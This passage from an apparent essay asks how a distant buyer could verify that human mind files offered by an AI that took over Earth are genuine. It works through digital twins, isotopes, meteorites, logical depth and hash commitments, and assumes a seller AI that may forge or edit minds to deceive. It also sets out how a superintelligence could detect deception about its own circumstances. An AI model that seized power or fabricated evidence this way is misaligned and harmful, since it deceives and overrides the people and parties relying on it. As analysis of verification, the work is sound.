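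*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports that digital twins mostly predict what an average person would say. The researchers split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from it. In one dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate stable differences from noise. About 61% of the variation in the departures was stable, and most of that came from particular quirks, such as liking jazz more than most people do but cilantro less. Digital twins recovered about a tenth of these quirks, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Fuller descriptions and different models helped little, and fine-tuning (further training on human answers) made the twins worse at recovering the quirks.

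Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, got better results from richer records. An AI interviewer talked for about two hours each with 1,052 Americans, who also filled in surveys. In the current version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations matched 72.8% of people's answers to a standard social survey, while people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so the simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency. But the interviews and surveys didn't help predict what people would do in economic games with real money at stake.

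Much of the gap between two-thirds and a tenth may depend on whether the records bear on the question, though the studies also used different measures. Ahn and colleagues found that twins did far better on support for government policies than on other topics, even though people had about as many stable quirks in both. If relevant records do make the difference, a mind that the seller builds from archives will be most accurate on the topics they cover and will tend towards the average human on others.

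Studies of conversation found similar results, though with tiny samples. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers found simulated replies at least as plausible as a person's real ones, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues used ten years of messages to build an AI that impersonated one of the paper's authors. The author's friends and colleagues chose the AI over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the AI in 13 of 20, but neither result is distinguishable from chance.

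Acquaintances caught the fake in one study but not clearly in the other, perhaps because of the rules. Wellyanto and colleagues had people chat about topics such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof, and barred questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" because they would have made the game too easy. Brunet expects strangers, colleagues and spouses to judge very differently, since a spouse knows how someone has changed over the years. So far, researchers have mostly tested whether an AI seems human in a short conversation.

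In all these experiments, the researchers had access to the real person or to someone who knew them. An alien buyer has neither, and would have no way to notice if a fitted mind differed from the original on a small preference, such as whether it liked cilantro.

### Cross-checking memories

If birthday questions are so effective, a buyer could wake two stored minds who claim to be sisters and put such questions to each of them separately. A village of a thousand minds would have 499,500 pairs to check. If a careless seller had invented each person separately, the sisters would remember different childhood kitchens. Inconsistencies in altered copies would be subtler. The dentist's fake neighbour would know Lisbon well, but nobody else in Lisbon would remember the neighbour unless the seller had altered them too.

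Agreement between two sisters' memories proves little when the same seller may have fabricated both minds. The seller could let everyone grow up in one simulated village, without checking any pair of minds for consistency. The sisters would remember the same kitchen because they had both lived in it, and they would misremember it differently, as real sisters do. The seller's cost would rise with the number of people, not with the much larger number of pairs.

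In a discussion of whether people could fool a superintelligence about whether it was in a simulation, Soares argued that lies are hard to contain. Suppose the AI's makers want to convince it that it has access to far more computing power than it does. The AI could use that power to factor a very large number, then let many of its later thoughts and actions depend on the factors. If the factors were false, many things would start to go wrong. The deceivers would have to find and falsify every check, and keep doing so as the AI got better at noticing connections. Soares thought this was possible but prohibitively difficult.

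A buyer could similarly trace what follows from a mind's memories. Someone who remembers a drought should also remember expensive bread, and a carpenter's brain should have a carpenter's motor skills. But the seller is in a much stronger position than Soares's deceivers, who were humans trying to fool something smarter than themselves. The seller is a superintelligence and may have had millions of years to prepare. Soares's AI could also run new experiments on the world around it, while the buyer has only a finished file that the seller has already checked for mistakes.

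Still, small mistakes add up. If a fabricated mind makes M independent claims that the buyer can check, and each has a chance e of being wrong, the buyer will detect the fake with probability 1 − (1 − e)^M. With ten thousand claims and an error rate of one in ten thousand, the buyer catches the fake about 63% of the time. If the seller cuts the error rate to one in a billion, even checking ten million claims exposes the fake only about 1% of the time. M may be very small if the buyer has no evidence from outside the seller's control.

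### Logical depth

A mind's structure might show that it had a long history, even to a buyer who knows nothing about Earth. The physicist Charles Bennett developed a mathematical version of this idea, called logical depth, which he explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012).

Any file could be the output of many different computer programs, and the shortest of them explains the file with the fewest unnecessary assumptions. Bennett measures a file's depth by how long the shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. A file of a trillion zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A file of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program just contains the list and prints it. A deep file also has a short program, but that program needs a great deal of computation to produce the file.

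More exactly, a file is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. Each extra bit is an unexplained coincidence that halves the program's plausibility as an explanation of the file, so with s = 100, a quick origin would need a coincidence with odds of about 1 in 10^30.

Under what Bennett calls a slow-growth law, a fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one except by very unlikely luck. His example is a flask of sterile broth. The laws of thermodynamics would allow the broth to turn into a culture of bacteria, but this doesn't happen unless someone adds a bacterium. The bacterium then quickly multiplies into billions, which hardly increases the depth because copying is easy. The depth comes from the billions of years it took to produce the first bacterium.

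A human mind is presumably deep, since it results from long evolution and decades of experience. The slow-growth law therefore rules out the possibility that a seller made the file quickly from nothing. It also rules out Davidson's Swampman, except by an extremely unlikely coincidence.

But a long simulation can satisfy the law as well as a real life can. Bennett considers replacing every chance event in Earth's history with the output of a deterministic formula, chosen so that the output looks random. The living things in this substitute world would be about as deep as the real ones. A seller that simulated a village for eighty years would produce villagers with eighty years of depth, and on Bostrom's figures the computation would be trivial.

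The seller wouldn't have to simulate evolution either, because it took over a planet full of evolved things. It could start from a genome, a library and a few brain scans, much as a broth fills quickly with bacteria once it has the first one. Bennett also defines depth relative to another object, as the time it takes to compute one thing when you already have the other. A new human may be very deep on its own but quite shallow relative to a thousand existing humans. The buyer would want to measure what the seller added, but it doesn't know what the seller started with.

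Even proof that a mind has great depth wouldn't show which history produced it. Bennett notes that the Sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but that the Sun has probably lost nearly all trace of where its sunspots used to be. A mind could likewise contain good evidence that it took a long time to make but no evidence of whether it was made on Earth.

The measurement is also impractical. Proving that a particular file is deep can take exponential effort, and proving that one is shallow is impossible in general, because there might always be a shorter program that nobody has found. A buyer that finds a short, fast program that produces the supposed human has caught the seller, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the mind is an original, because the seller may have hidden the program well.

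## Physical evidence from Earth

A buyer that can't tell from a mind's file whether it is genuine could also ask for a physical object, such as a frozen brain, a skeleton or a piece of the planet. Physical objects are harder to fake than data because their mix of atoms depends on where and when they formed.

### What matter records about its origin

Most elements come in several isotopes, which behave almost identically in chemistry but differ in mass. Different stars made them in different proportions, and the cloud that became the Solar System never mixed them perfectly. *The cosmochemistry of planetary systems* (Bizzarro, Johansen and Dorn, 2025) describes how scientists use the remaining differences to identify where material formed. Earth, Mars and the asteroids that formed near the Sun have one blend of isotopes, and water-rich asteroids from further out have another.

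The isotopic differences are tiny but measurable. Young, Kohl and colleagues (2016), in *Oxygen isotopic evidence for vigorous mixing during the Moon-forming Giant Impact*, use a measure of oxygen-17 that is about 300 parts per million higher for Mars than for Earth, and about 250 lower for the asteroid Vesta. They found no difference between Earth and the Moon to within 5 parts per million. Hopp, Dauphas and colleagues (2025), in *The Moon-forming impactor Theia originated from the inner Solar System*, found that Earth and the Moon also match in iron isotopes. So isotopes can distinguish an Earth rock from a Martian one, but not reliably from a lunar one.

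*Homogeneous accretion of the Earth in the inner Solar System* (Sossi and Bower, 2026) compared ten isotope ratios in Earth's mantle, Mars and twelve groups of meteorites. Earth was at one extreme, and no mixture of known meteorites would reproduce it. A buyer with a few grams of rock could therefore rule out most other sources in the Solar System. But the ratios mostly vary together, and two underlying factors account for 90–97% of the variation, so a forger who knew the pattern would have to get roughly two numbers right.

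Researchers disagree about how Earth got its blend. Bizzarro and colleagues think it grew partly from pebbles that drifted in from the outer Solar System, while Sossi and Bower calculate that such material makes up less than 2% of the planet. A buyer can ignore this dispute because it only needs to know what the blend is.

Radioactive atoms can be used to date minerals because half of any batch decays in a fixed time, the half-life T. If a mineral formed with none of the decay product and has lost none since, its age is T × log₂(1 + D/P), where D is the number of product atoms it now contains and P is the number of parent atoms. Scientists have used a related method, which compares lead isotopes, to date the first solids in the Solar System to 4,567.3 million years ago, give or take 160,000 years.

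### How scientists traced meteorites to Mars

The best precedent for tracing an object to its planet is the study of the SNCs, volcanic meteorites named after Shergotty, Nakhla and Chassigny, where three of them fell. *SNC meteorites*, an early paper on their origin, describes nine of these rocks, which crystallized about 1.3 billion years ago. That is strangely recent for rocks from an asteroid, because asteroids that melted did so near the beginning of the Solar System, before the radioactive aluminium that heated them decayed. Some researchers therefore suspected that the rocks came from Mars, while others still thought they came from an asteroid.

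In 1976, NASA's Viking landers measured the Martian air. They found about 3,000 atoms of argon-40 for each atom of argon-36, roughly ten times the ratio on Earth. They also found about 2.5 atoms of xenon-129 for each atom of xenon-132, compared with about one on Earth.

Researchers found the matching gas in EETA79001, an Antarctic meteorite containing pockets of glass. In 1983, *Martian Gases in an Antarctic Meteorite?* by Bogard and Johnson reported that gas trapped in the shocked parts of the rock had an argon ratio of at least 2,000 and a xenon ratio of at least 2. These ratios were much closer to Viking's results than to those of gases usually found in meteorites. *The case for a martian origin of the shergottites* added that the glass contained unusually heavy nitrogen, as Martian air does, but the surrounding rock didn't.

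Air can get into glass when an impact melts rock. In *Isotopic Composition of Trapped and Cosmogenic Noble Gases in Several Martian Meteorites*, Garrison and Bogard attribute the gas trapped in the meteorites to a shock near the Martian surface, and cite laboratory experiments in which such shocks hardly changed the proportions of the gases. To separate Martian air from other gases, they heated each sample in steps and discarded the gas that came out first, which was mostly Earth air clinging to the grains. They then subtracted the argon that cosmic rays had produced in the rock on its way to Earth.

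By 2000, the case for a Martian origin was very strong. Treiman, Gleason and Bogard (2000), in *The SNC meteorites are from Mars*, argued that any other source would have to be practically identical to Mars. But the meteorite measurements still didn't match Viking's perfectly. Garrison and Bogard's best samples gave an argon-40 to argon-36 ratio of about 1,850, far below Viking's 3,000. The meteorites also suggested an argon-36 to argon-38 ratio near 4. Viking had narrowed that ratio only to between 4 and 7. In the Sun, Jupiter and Earth's air, it is between 5.3 and 5.6.

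NASA's Curiosity rover later settled both questions. Atreya, Trainer and colleagues (2013), in *Primordial argon isotope fractionation in the atmosphere of Mars*, reported a ratio of argon-36 to argon-38 of 4.2 ± 0.1 and listed a ratio of argon-40 to argon-36 of 1,900 ± 300. The meteorites had given more accurate values than Viking. JPL's *NASA Rover Confirms Mars Origin of Some Meteorites* (2013) noted that the new measurement could also identify rocks wrongly attributed to Mars.

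The gas in the meteorite's glass proved its origin only because the landers had independently measured Martian air. An alien buyer likewise needs its own record of Earth, one that the seller could not have altered. Without it, the buyer can establish that a rock has unusual isotopes, but not that they match Earth's.

A forger in 1983 who copied Viking's published argon ratio into a piece of glass would have fooled everyone until Curiosity's corrected measurement exposed the fake thirty years later. A buyer therefore benefits from measuring properties the forger didn't know about. In this scenario, however, the seller has Earth itself, so it doesn't depend on published figures.

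### The moon rock that was petrified wood

In October 1969, when the Apollo 11 astronauts visited the Netherlands, the American ambassador gave a stone to Willem Drees, a former prime minister. The stone later entered the Rijksmuseum, the Dutch national museum, as a moon rock, but it was actually petrified wood. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Museum moon rock is revealed as wood* (2009), the museum had vetted it by phoning NASA, which replied that the Netherlands could well have received a moon rock. Nobody doubted the stone because it came from a prime minister's collection. History News Network's *'Moon rock' given to Holland by Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin* gives its supposed value as £308,000.

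After the Rijksmuseum exhibited its supposed moon rock in 2006, a space expert objected that NASA was unlikely to have given away moon rocks three months after the landing. Geologists could see at a glance that the stone was probably not lunar, because it was reddish, unlike lunar samples. Moon Hoax Debunked's *How come the Moon rock donated to Holland is fake?* (2017) reports that a fragment contained quartz and cell-like structures typical of petrified wood. The museum's catalogue entry, *Maansteen, door Drees ontvangen van de Amerikaanse ambassadeur*, now describes the object as 89.5 grams of petrified wood. It also quotes the plaque, which commemorates the astronauts' visit and does not mention the Moon.

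The museum had checked who owned the stone, but nobody had tested it. Its history was believable because the ambassador, the visit and the prime minister were all real. Isotope tests might not have helped much, since Earth and the Moon match so closely. Geologists could tell the stone was not lunar because they knew what real lunar rock looks like. STFC's *The Dutch Apollo 11 Goodwill display contains genuine Moon rocks* (2024) describes how researchers used X-rays to authenticate a real Apollo 11 sample that is also in the Netherlands. An alien buyer has no genuine human to use for comparison, much as an arms inspector may have no warhead known to be real.

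### Brains, bodies, fossils and sediments

Suppose the buyer has some independent record of Earth, and the seller offers physical samples. The table shows what each sample could establish if genuine.

| Sample | About Earth | About the human species | About one mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sediment | Isotope blend, age, past climate | Signs of farming and industry | Nothing |
| Fossil skeleton | Age, if still in its rock | Anatomy and diet | Almost nothing |
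| Preserved body | Isotope blend | Genome and anatomy | Illnesses, region of childhood |
| Preserved brain | Isotope blend | How human brains work | Possibly the memories themselves |

The best evidence of an old sample's age is often in the rock around it. *Water is a preservative of microbes* describes cells that researchers saw inside salt crystals 830 million years old, so biological structure can last long enough for a distant buyer to examine it. But researchers dated the crystals from volcanic rocks above and below the salt, and a buyer who received only a crystal would not have that evidence.

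A buyer that measured Earth's atmosphere through a telescope before the takeover might want to compare it with air trapped in a mineral. *Fluid inclusions* warns that gases dissolve in water to different degrees. The ratio of nitrogen to argon is about 84 in a bubble of pure air but only about 38 in fresh water exposed to the same air. A buyer that didn't know this could reject a genuine sample.

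A body carries a little evidence about its owner's life. Tooth enamel forms in childhood and takes up strontium from local food and water, with an isotope ratio that depends on the bedrock. A mind that remembers growing up in Lisbon should come with teeth that match Lisbon's geology. However, a seller inventing memories could choose them to match the teeth.

Radioactive decay can show how old a frozen brain is. The brain contains about five grams of potassium, a small fraction of which is radioactive and slowly turns into calcium and argon. After 500 million years in an airtight case, it would have produced roughly 15 micrograms of argon-40, which is easily enough to measure. A newly made brain would contain almost none, so this test could catch a seller that waited for a buyer before making its fakes, unless the seller added the argon.

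The same radioactivity would give the tissue about five times the dose that manufacturers commonly use to sterilize surgical equipment. The brain's wiring might survive this, but some molecular detail probably wouldn't. An honest seller would have good reason to scan the brains early and rely on the files, even though a brain is much better evidence than a file.

### Forging matter atom by atom

A superintelligence might be able to defeat all these tests by building objects atom by atom. Isotope ratios and mineral ages are both measured by counting atoms, so a forger who puts the right number of lead atoms beside the uranium atoms in a new crystal can make it look four billion years old.

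One reply is that forgery gets harder as the amount and variety of matter increase. To fake a large rock, a forger has to reproduce its trapped gases, the radiation damage in its crystals, the slow drift of atoms between those crystals, and the way these features fit together. If the buyer chooses its tests only after delivery, the forger has to get everything right in advance.

The reply is correct but doesn't help much with small samples. Suppose that placing one atom takes a million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit at room temperature, which is thousands of times the energy of a chemical bond. The energy for various forgeries is then:

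- Eight billion brains, at about 10^26 atoms each, would take about 8 microseconds of the Sun's output.
- A cubic kilometre of rock would take about 0.6 milliseconds.
- The whole Earth would take about 32 years.

Only the last of these would strain the energy supply of an owner of many stars, and even that might be manageable. These estimates cover only energy, and the machinery could turn out to be slow or unreliable. But a buyer that relies on the energy needed to place atoms should ask for something close to a planet in size.

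A forger also needs to know what to copy, and physical evidence is more useful against one that doesn't. For example, an AI from another star that picked up Earth's television broadcasts might claim to have rescued humanity. It may know a lot about human behaviour but very little about the isotopes in Earth's mantle. A buyer who knows about them could expose the impostor by examining a few rocks.

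Physical evidence from Earth can't show whether a seller that really took over Earth is offering forged minds. The seller can dig up real rocks, bones and sediments, and it can build a brain from Earth's atoms. That brain will pass every isotope test for Earth origin, even if the arrangement of its neurons is invented.

### What quantum physics adds

A forger doesn't need to copy a brain's exact quantum state, so forgery is possible despite the no-cloning theorem, which says that no machine can make a perfect copy of an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Anyone with good instruments can measure and reproduce isotope ratios and the connections between neurons. The buyer also has no record of the real brain's quantum state, so it could not tell whether a copy was perfect. And if a mind did depend on an uncopyable state, an honest seller couldn't have put that mind into a file either.

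The theorem helps only a buyer that prepared long ago. The physicist Stephen Wiesner proposed banknotes containing particles whose quantum states are known only to the bank. In the standard version, a counterfeiter trying to turn one note into two has at most a 3/4 chance per particle of both passing the bank's check, or about 1 in 3 trillion for a note with 100 particles. If a buyer had left such a token on Earth before the takeover and its quantum states had lasted, a seller could prove it had access to something from Earth by returning the token. But the token would have no connection to anyone's mind, and a buyer that could visit Earth back then could have recorded what it saw instead.

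### Sending a probe to look

A suspicious buyer could send its own probe to the Solar System instead of accepting samples. It would wait D/v + D/c for the probe's report, where D is the distance, v is the probe's speed and c is the speed of light, at which the report travels back. For a buyer 1,000 light-years away with a probe that travels at a tenth of the speed of light, the wait is 11,000 years. If the two civilizations meet 300 million light-years from the Sun and the probe travels at half the speed of light, the wait is 900 million years, or slightly more because the universe is expanding. The files can be stored that long, but the seller may find another buyer in the meantime.

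If the seller has taken the planets apart for material, Earth's atoms still exist but may be mixed with those of its neighbours. Sossi and Bower's results suggest that Venus and Mercury have even more extreme blends than Earth, so a mixture of Venus and Mars could resemble Earth in many of the ratios they studied. The probe might then learn only that the material came from the inner Solar System.

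Dismantling Earth would also erase most of the ages recorded in its rocks. When rock melts, argon escapes and lead separates from uranium, which resets the radiometric clocks. The probe could perhaps work out when the seller melted the crust, which would at least date the industrial work that followed the takeover. Older evidence might survive in places the seller hadn't mined, such as distant comets or fragments that asteroid impacts had knocked off Earth. Spacecraft that left before the takeover, such as the Voyagers with their records, would be far outside the planetary region.

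If the seller has left Earth intact, which Greenblatt thinks would take very little of its resources, a visit is much more informative. The probe can choose where to drill, so a forger would have to fake every place it might choose. Most of the ocean floor sinks back into the mantle within about 200 million years, but sediments on the continents can last far longer. If the probe sampled enough of them, it would find bones, plastics and the remains of cities. This would be excellent evidence that a technological species had lived there, unless the seller had captured the probe and forged its report.

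### A real planet and an invented person

Even after a successful visit, a buyer learns only about Earth and humanity, not about the particular people whose files are for sale. Isotopes in the crystal that holds a file can show where the seller got the crystal, but not whether the file is genuine. The seller could store the file of an invented woman in a diamond made of carbon from Earth and deliver it with a real thigh bone and a piece of Lisbon limestone. All three objects would pass every physical test even though the woman never existed.

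The buyer can do better if the seller has kept the brain. It can run its own scan of the tissue and check the result against the file. A match would show that the file describes that brain, but the buyer would still have to establish that the brain grew in someone who lived on Earth and that the seller didn't build it. Even an honest seller might have destroyed the brain after scanning it, for lack of storage space or out of worry about radiation. The buyer would then have nothing physical to test that could connect the file to a person.

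## Records fixed before contact

A buyer that has only a file can still ask how old it is. If the seller fixed the file's contents before learning anything about the buyer, it can't have tailored the mind to the buyer's tests. Cryptography can prove this with very little data, though the proof is limited in scope.

### Fingerprints for files

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires that the function be easy to compute and that it be infeasible to find a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same hash. Collisions always exist, because there are infinitely many files and only finitely many hashes, but with a good function nobody can find one.

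A hash can serve as a commitment, a short published value that fixes a record's content without revealing it. The owner publishes the hash now and the record later, and anyone can then hash the record and check that the result matches the published value. Until then, the hash reveals almost nothing unless the content is easy to guess. If a record states only whether a woman had a brother, someone can hash both possible answers and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it prevents this.

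A hash also has to be made after its document. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta point out in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992) that nobody can make up a document to fit a hash that already exists. So if a buyer received a hash a million years ago and the seller now presents a matching file, the file is at least a million years old.

### Eight billion scans in 64 bytes

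One hash can cover any number of files if the owner arranges them in a Merkle tree. Suppose the seller has scanned eight billion people and uses a 64-byte (512-bit) hash.

1. It hashes each scan, which gives eight billion hashes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four billion.
3. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. That takes 33 rounds, since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion.
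4. It broadcasts the root, along with the number of scans.

If the seller later changes one memory in one scan, that scan's hash and every hash above it will change, including the root. At the earlier estimate of 2.4 zettabytes of raw images per brain, the 64-byte root fixes the content of about 2 × 10^31 bytes.

To sell one woman's mind, the seller hands over her file and the 33 other hashes needed to compute the root from it. These hashes total 2,112 bytes, and the seller adds a note of which hash goes on the left at each step. The buyer recomputes the root and compares it with the root it received long ago, without seeing anyone else's scan. The seller could also cut each scan into one-megabyte pieces and build a tree over those. A proof for one piece would then need 85 hashes, or about 5 kilobytes, and the buyer could choose pieces to inspect before paying for the rest.

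The root travels at the speed of light, so it reaches the buyer before the ships do. If the buyer is 300 million light-years away, the root arrives 300 million years ahead of ships travelling at half the speed of light, and about three million years ahead of ships travelling at 99% of it.

A seller could cheat by broadcasting a thousand different roots, each covering a different set of invented people, and later mentioning only the one that suits the buyer. The buyer should therefore keep every root it hears from that part of the sky and ask the seller to account for all of them. A seller that sends different roots in different directions is harder to catch, unless buyers share the roots they receive.

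### Who witnesses the date

Haber and Stornetta wanted to stop even a dishonest time-stamping service from issuing false dates. In their first scheme, the service includes part of the previous customers' requests in each new certificate. The service can't insert a backdated document, because other customers already hold the certificates that would have to follow it. The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and prints its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020).

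The remaining way to cheat is to fake a whole chain, longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. That is impractical for a company in New Jersey, but easy for a seller that controls every customer, every copy of the newspaper and every roll of library microfilm.

The second scheme fails in the same way. It uses the document's hash to pick k witnesses at random, and each of them signs the date. If a fraction ε of possible witnesses is corrupt, a cheat has to try about ε^−k documents to find one whose hash picks only corrupt witnesses. With 1,000 witnesses and 90% of the population corrupt, that is about 10^46 tries. After a takeover, every possible witness is corrupt (ε = 1), so the first try works.

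A date is convincing only if somebody outside the seller's reach recorded it, and the best candidate is the buyer itself. Nobody can recall or edit a radio signal that has left the Solar System. The buyer must still check where the signal came from, because a relay ship on the line between Earth and the buyer could have sent it much later. In principle, the buyer could tell the difference with an array of receivers spread across a light-year. For a source 300 million light-years away, the curve of the wavefront delays the signal at the edge of the array by about 50 milliseconds, and the delay is longer for a closer source.

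### What each date rules out

A commitment proves that a record existed by a certain date, but not that the record is true. Haber and Stornetta treat a time-stamp only as evidence that a document "has not been back-dated". If the seller invents records of eight billion people before broadcasting the root, those records will pass every later check against it.

The date can still help. Haber and Stornetta call documents "tamper-unpredictable" when nobody had the knowledge or motive to falsify them until long afterwards. Their example is a company that stamps all its papers daily, before anyone knows which will turn out to be incriminating. The value of a commitment to minds likewise depends on what the person or AI making it could have faked at the time, and what motive they had to fake it.

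| Who commits, and when | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, before takeover | The seller invented or edited the committed records | Human errors and lies, and whether the mind on offer came from the person described |
| The seller, soon after takeover | The seller invented or edited the minds later, with more computers | Minds it had already invented or edited |
| The seller, just before contact | The seller tailored the minds to the buyer's questions | Everything it did in the ages before |

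**Humans, before takeover.** This is by far the best date for a commitment, but humans have no brain scans to commit to. They could commit to genomes, diaries, medical images and census returns. A buyer could then trust that the seller hadn't rewritten those records, and check the minds against them. But the seller can also read the records and invent minds that match them.

A forged mind would be harder to fit to a secret that exists only in someone's head. Suppose a woman memorizes 48 words picked at random from a list of 2,048, broadcasts their hash and burns the paper they were written on. Nobody could guess the words, since there are about 2^528 possibilities. A seller that later produces them must have scanned her brain, made her talk or used a camera to watch her memorize them. If a million volunteers did this, a seller that had collected no one could not produce any volunteer's words.

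The words wouldn't show that the rest of the file is hers, because the seller could extract them and put them into an invented mind. But the seller would have to reach each volunteer first, and the main advantage of faking minds was avoiding that work.

**The seller, soon after takeover.** An early commitment prevents a lying seller from waiting for better computers to make its fakes. Suppose the seller starts with 10^23 operations per second, which is probably within a factor of ten of what the world's AI chips can do today. On Bostrom's range for the brain's computing speed, it would need between 240 and 240,000 years to simulate eight billion lives of thirty years each. A planet-sized computer could do it in less than a microsecond, so the seller has to commit before it builds anything like that.

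An honest seller may also be unable to meet the deadline. If it froze the brains to scan later, then by the time it scanned them it could also invent people. The seller could perhaps commit early to quick measurements, such as genomes and coarse images of each brain, and later show that the detailed scans agree with them. A forger would then have to plan its fakes around those measurements before it was able to make the fakes.

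A root that the seller fixes just before contact proves very little about Earth, but it stops the seller from improving its story during the negotiations. The buyer can then choose at random which minds to wake and which memories to compare, and the seller can't repair a contradiction after hearing the question. However, there may be no contradictions to find if the seller has had a hundred million years to remove them.

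### Breaking the hash with a star

All of this assumes that the seller can't find hash collisions. With a collision, the seller could commit to a genuine scan and an altered version using the same hash, and decide later which to sell.

Finding two inputs with the same n-bit hash by brute force takes about 2^(n/2) tries, for the same reason that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely. Finding an input that matches a hash someone else has already published takes about 2^n tries. It is therefore much harder for a seller to replace human records whose hashes are already public than to cheat on a hash it publishes itself.

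Ordinary computing erases bits, and erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, that is 2.9 × 10^−23 joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 joules each second, enough for about 10^49 erasures. The table is based on an assumed 100,000 erasures per try.

| Hash length | Tries to find a collision | Time with one Sun, at the physical limit | Time with one Sun, a million times less efficient |
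|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 3 × 10^38 | 3 microseconds | 3 seconds |
| 512 bits | 10^77 | 3 × 10^25 years | 3 × 10^31 years |
| 1,024 bits | 10^154 | 3 × 10^102 years | 3 × 10^108 years |

A 256-bit hash, the kind that secures most things on Earth today, is useless for a seller's own commitment because the seller could break it in seconds. Breaking a 512-bit hash would take far longer than stars will shine.

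A 512-bit hash may still be too short against a seller who can use every reachable star. With 10^20 stars powering computers at the physical limit, the search would take about 280,000 years. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing most bits, would loosen that limit. A 1,024-bit hash should satisfy anyone, and it lengthens the broadcast only to 128 bytes. If every atom in the observable universe tried a million billion hashes a second for 30 billion years, the total would be about 10^113 tries, far short of the 10^154 needed.

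Quantum computers change this less than many people expect. In theory, one could find a collision in a 512-bit hash in about 2^171 steps, but most of those steps must run in sequence, and splitting the work among many machines loses the saving over classical search. For matching a published hash, quantum search roughly halves the effective length, which is another reason for humans to use at least 512 bits.

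Haber and Stornetta hoped that format rules would make cheating harder, since most collisions would be gibberish. Only about one in 128^N strings of N bytes is acceptable English text. Format rules don't protect brain scans in the same way, because scans contain so much noise that the seller can vary trillions of bits without anyone noticing.

### Breaking the hash with mathematics

A seller that found a flaw in the hash function could attack it faster than by brute force and might not need a star at all. Nobody has proved that any practical hash function is free of such flaws. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that cryptography depends on problems that people suspect are hard because nobody has found an easy way to solve them. If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve,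 then secure hash functions don't exist. That question was still open in December 2026. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't show that secure hash functions exist, because the problems that cryptographers use could still be easy in nearly every case.

AI systems have started to find flaws of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours to halve the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Its results on hash functions were much weaker, improving existing attacks on SHA-1 and Poseidon by less than a factor of ten, or about three bits.

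*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes how AI agents broke several published designs more thoroughly in August. One was a commitment scheme whose commitments could be opened to any message, which is what a dishonest seller would want. Another was a signature scheme's hash, which gave the same output for two readable messages of equal length. In each case the fault lay in how the designers had combined the parts, not in the underlying hard problem.

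The standard hash functions have held up so far. SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 steps, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer steps. The record stood at 31 steps for more than a decade before Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 37 in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*. Their attack is still 27 steps short of the full function.

The cryptographer JP Aumasson, who co-designed the hash function BLAKE3, expects this to continue. His *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) argues that functions like SHA-3 and BLAKE3 have no mathematical structure for a clever attacker to exploit. BLAKE3 is a long sequence of simple operations, chosen so that each disrupts the patterns that would help an attacker untangle the others. Aumasson makes an exception for functions built from neat algebra, such as Poseidon.

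On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Antipov (2026), in *Мы знаем, как взломать интернет и биткоин. Но вам не скажем*, lists SLH-DSA among those standards. This is mildly good news for hashing, because SLH-DSA is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions. However, its security depends mostly on how hard it is to match a given hash, and much less on how hard it is to find collisions.

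A buyer can't learn much from today's results about what a seller could do with a hundred million years to think, though Aumasson may well be right about language models.

The owner of a time-stamped document normally renews the stamp before the old hash function breaks, using a new function to stamp the document and its old certificate together. The 1991 paper had proposed stamping only the certificate, an error that Bayer and colleagues corrected. Renewal doesn't help an alien buyer who holds 64 bytes and no document, because only the seller can do it, and the seller may be the one who has broken the old function.

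The seller probably also picks the function, since it broadcasts before it has met anyone. Haber and Stornetta warned that a dishonest user might choose one with easy collisions. The best remedy available is to use several different functions. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that, after Anthropic published attacks on another family of codes in November 2026, a panel of cryptographers advised organizations to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Following that advice, a seller could broadcast ten roots for the same scans, made with ten unrelated functions. To cheat, it would need two files that collide under all ten. A buyer who hears only one root, made with a strange function, has good reason to be suspicious.

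### Why a signed scan is no better

A seller might offer signatures as well as hashes. A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can make and anyone can check. Camera makers use signatures to vouch for photographs under the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The camera signs each picture when it is taken, and editing programs add signed notes of what they changed. In principle, a brain scanner could sign its scans too.

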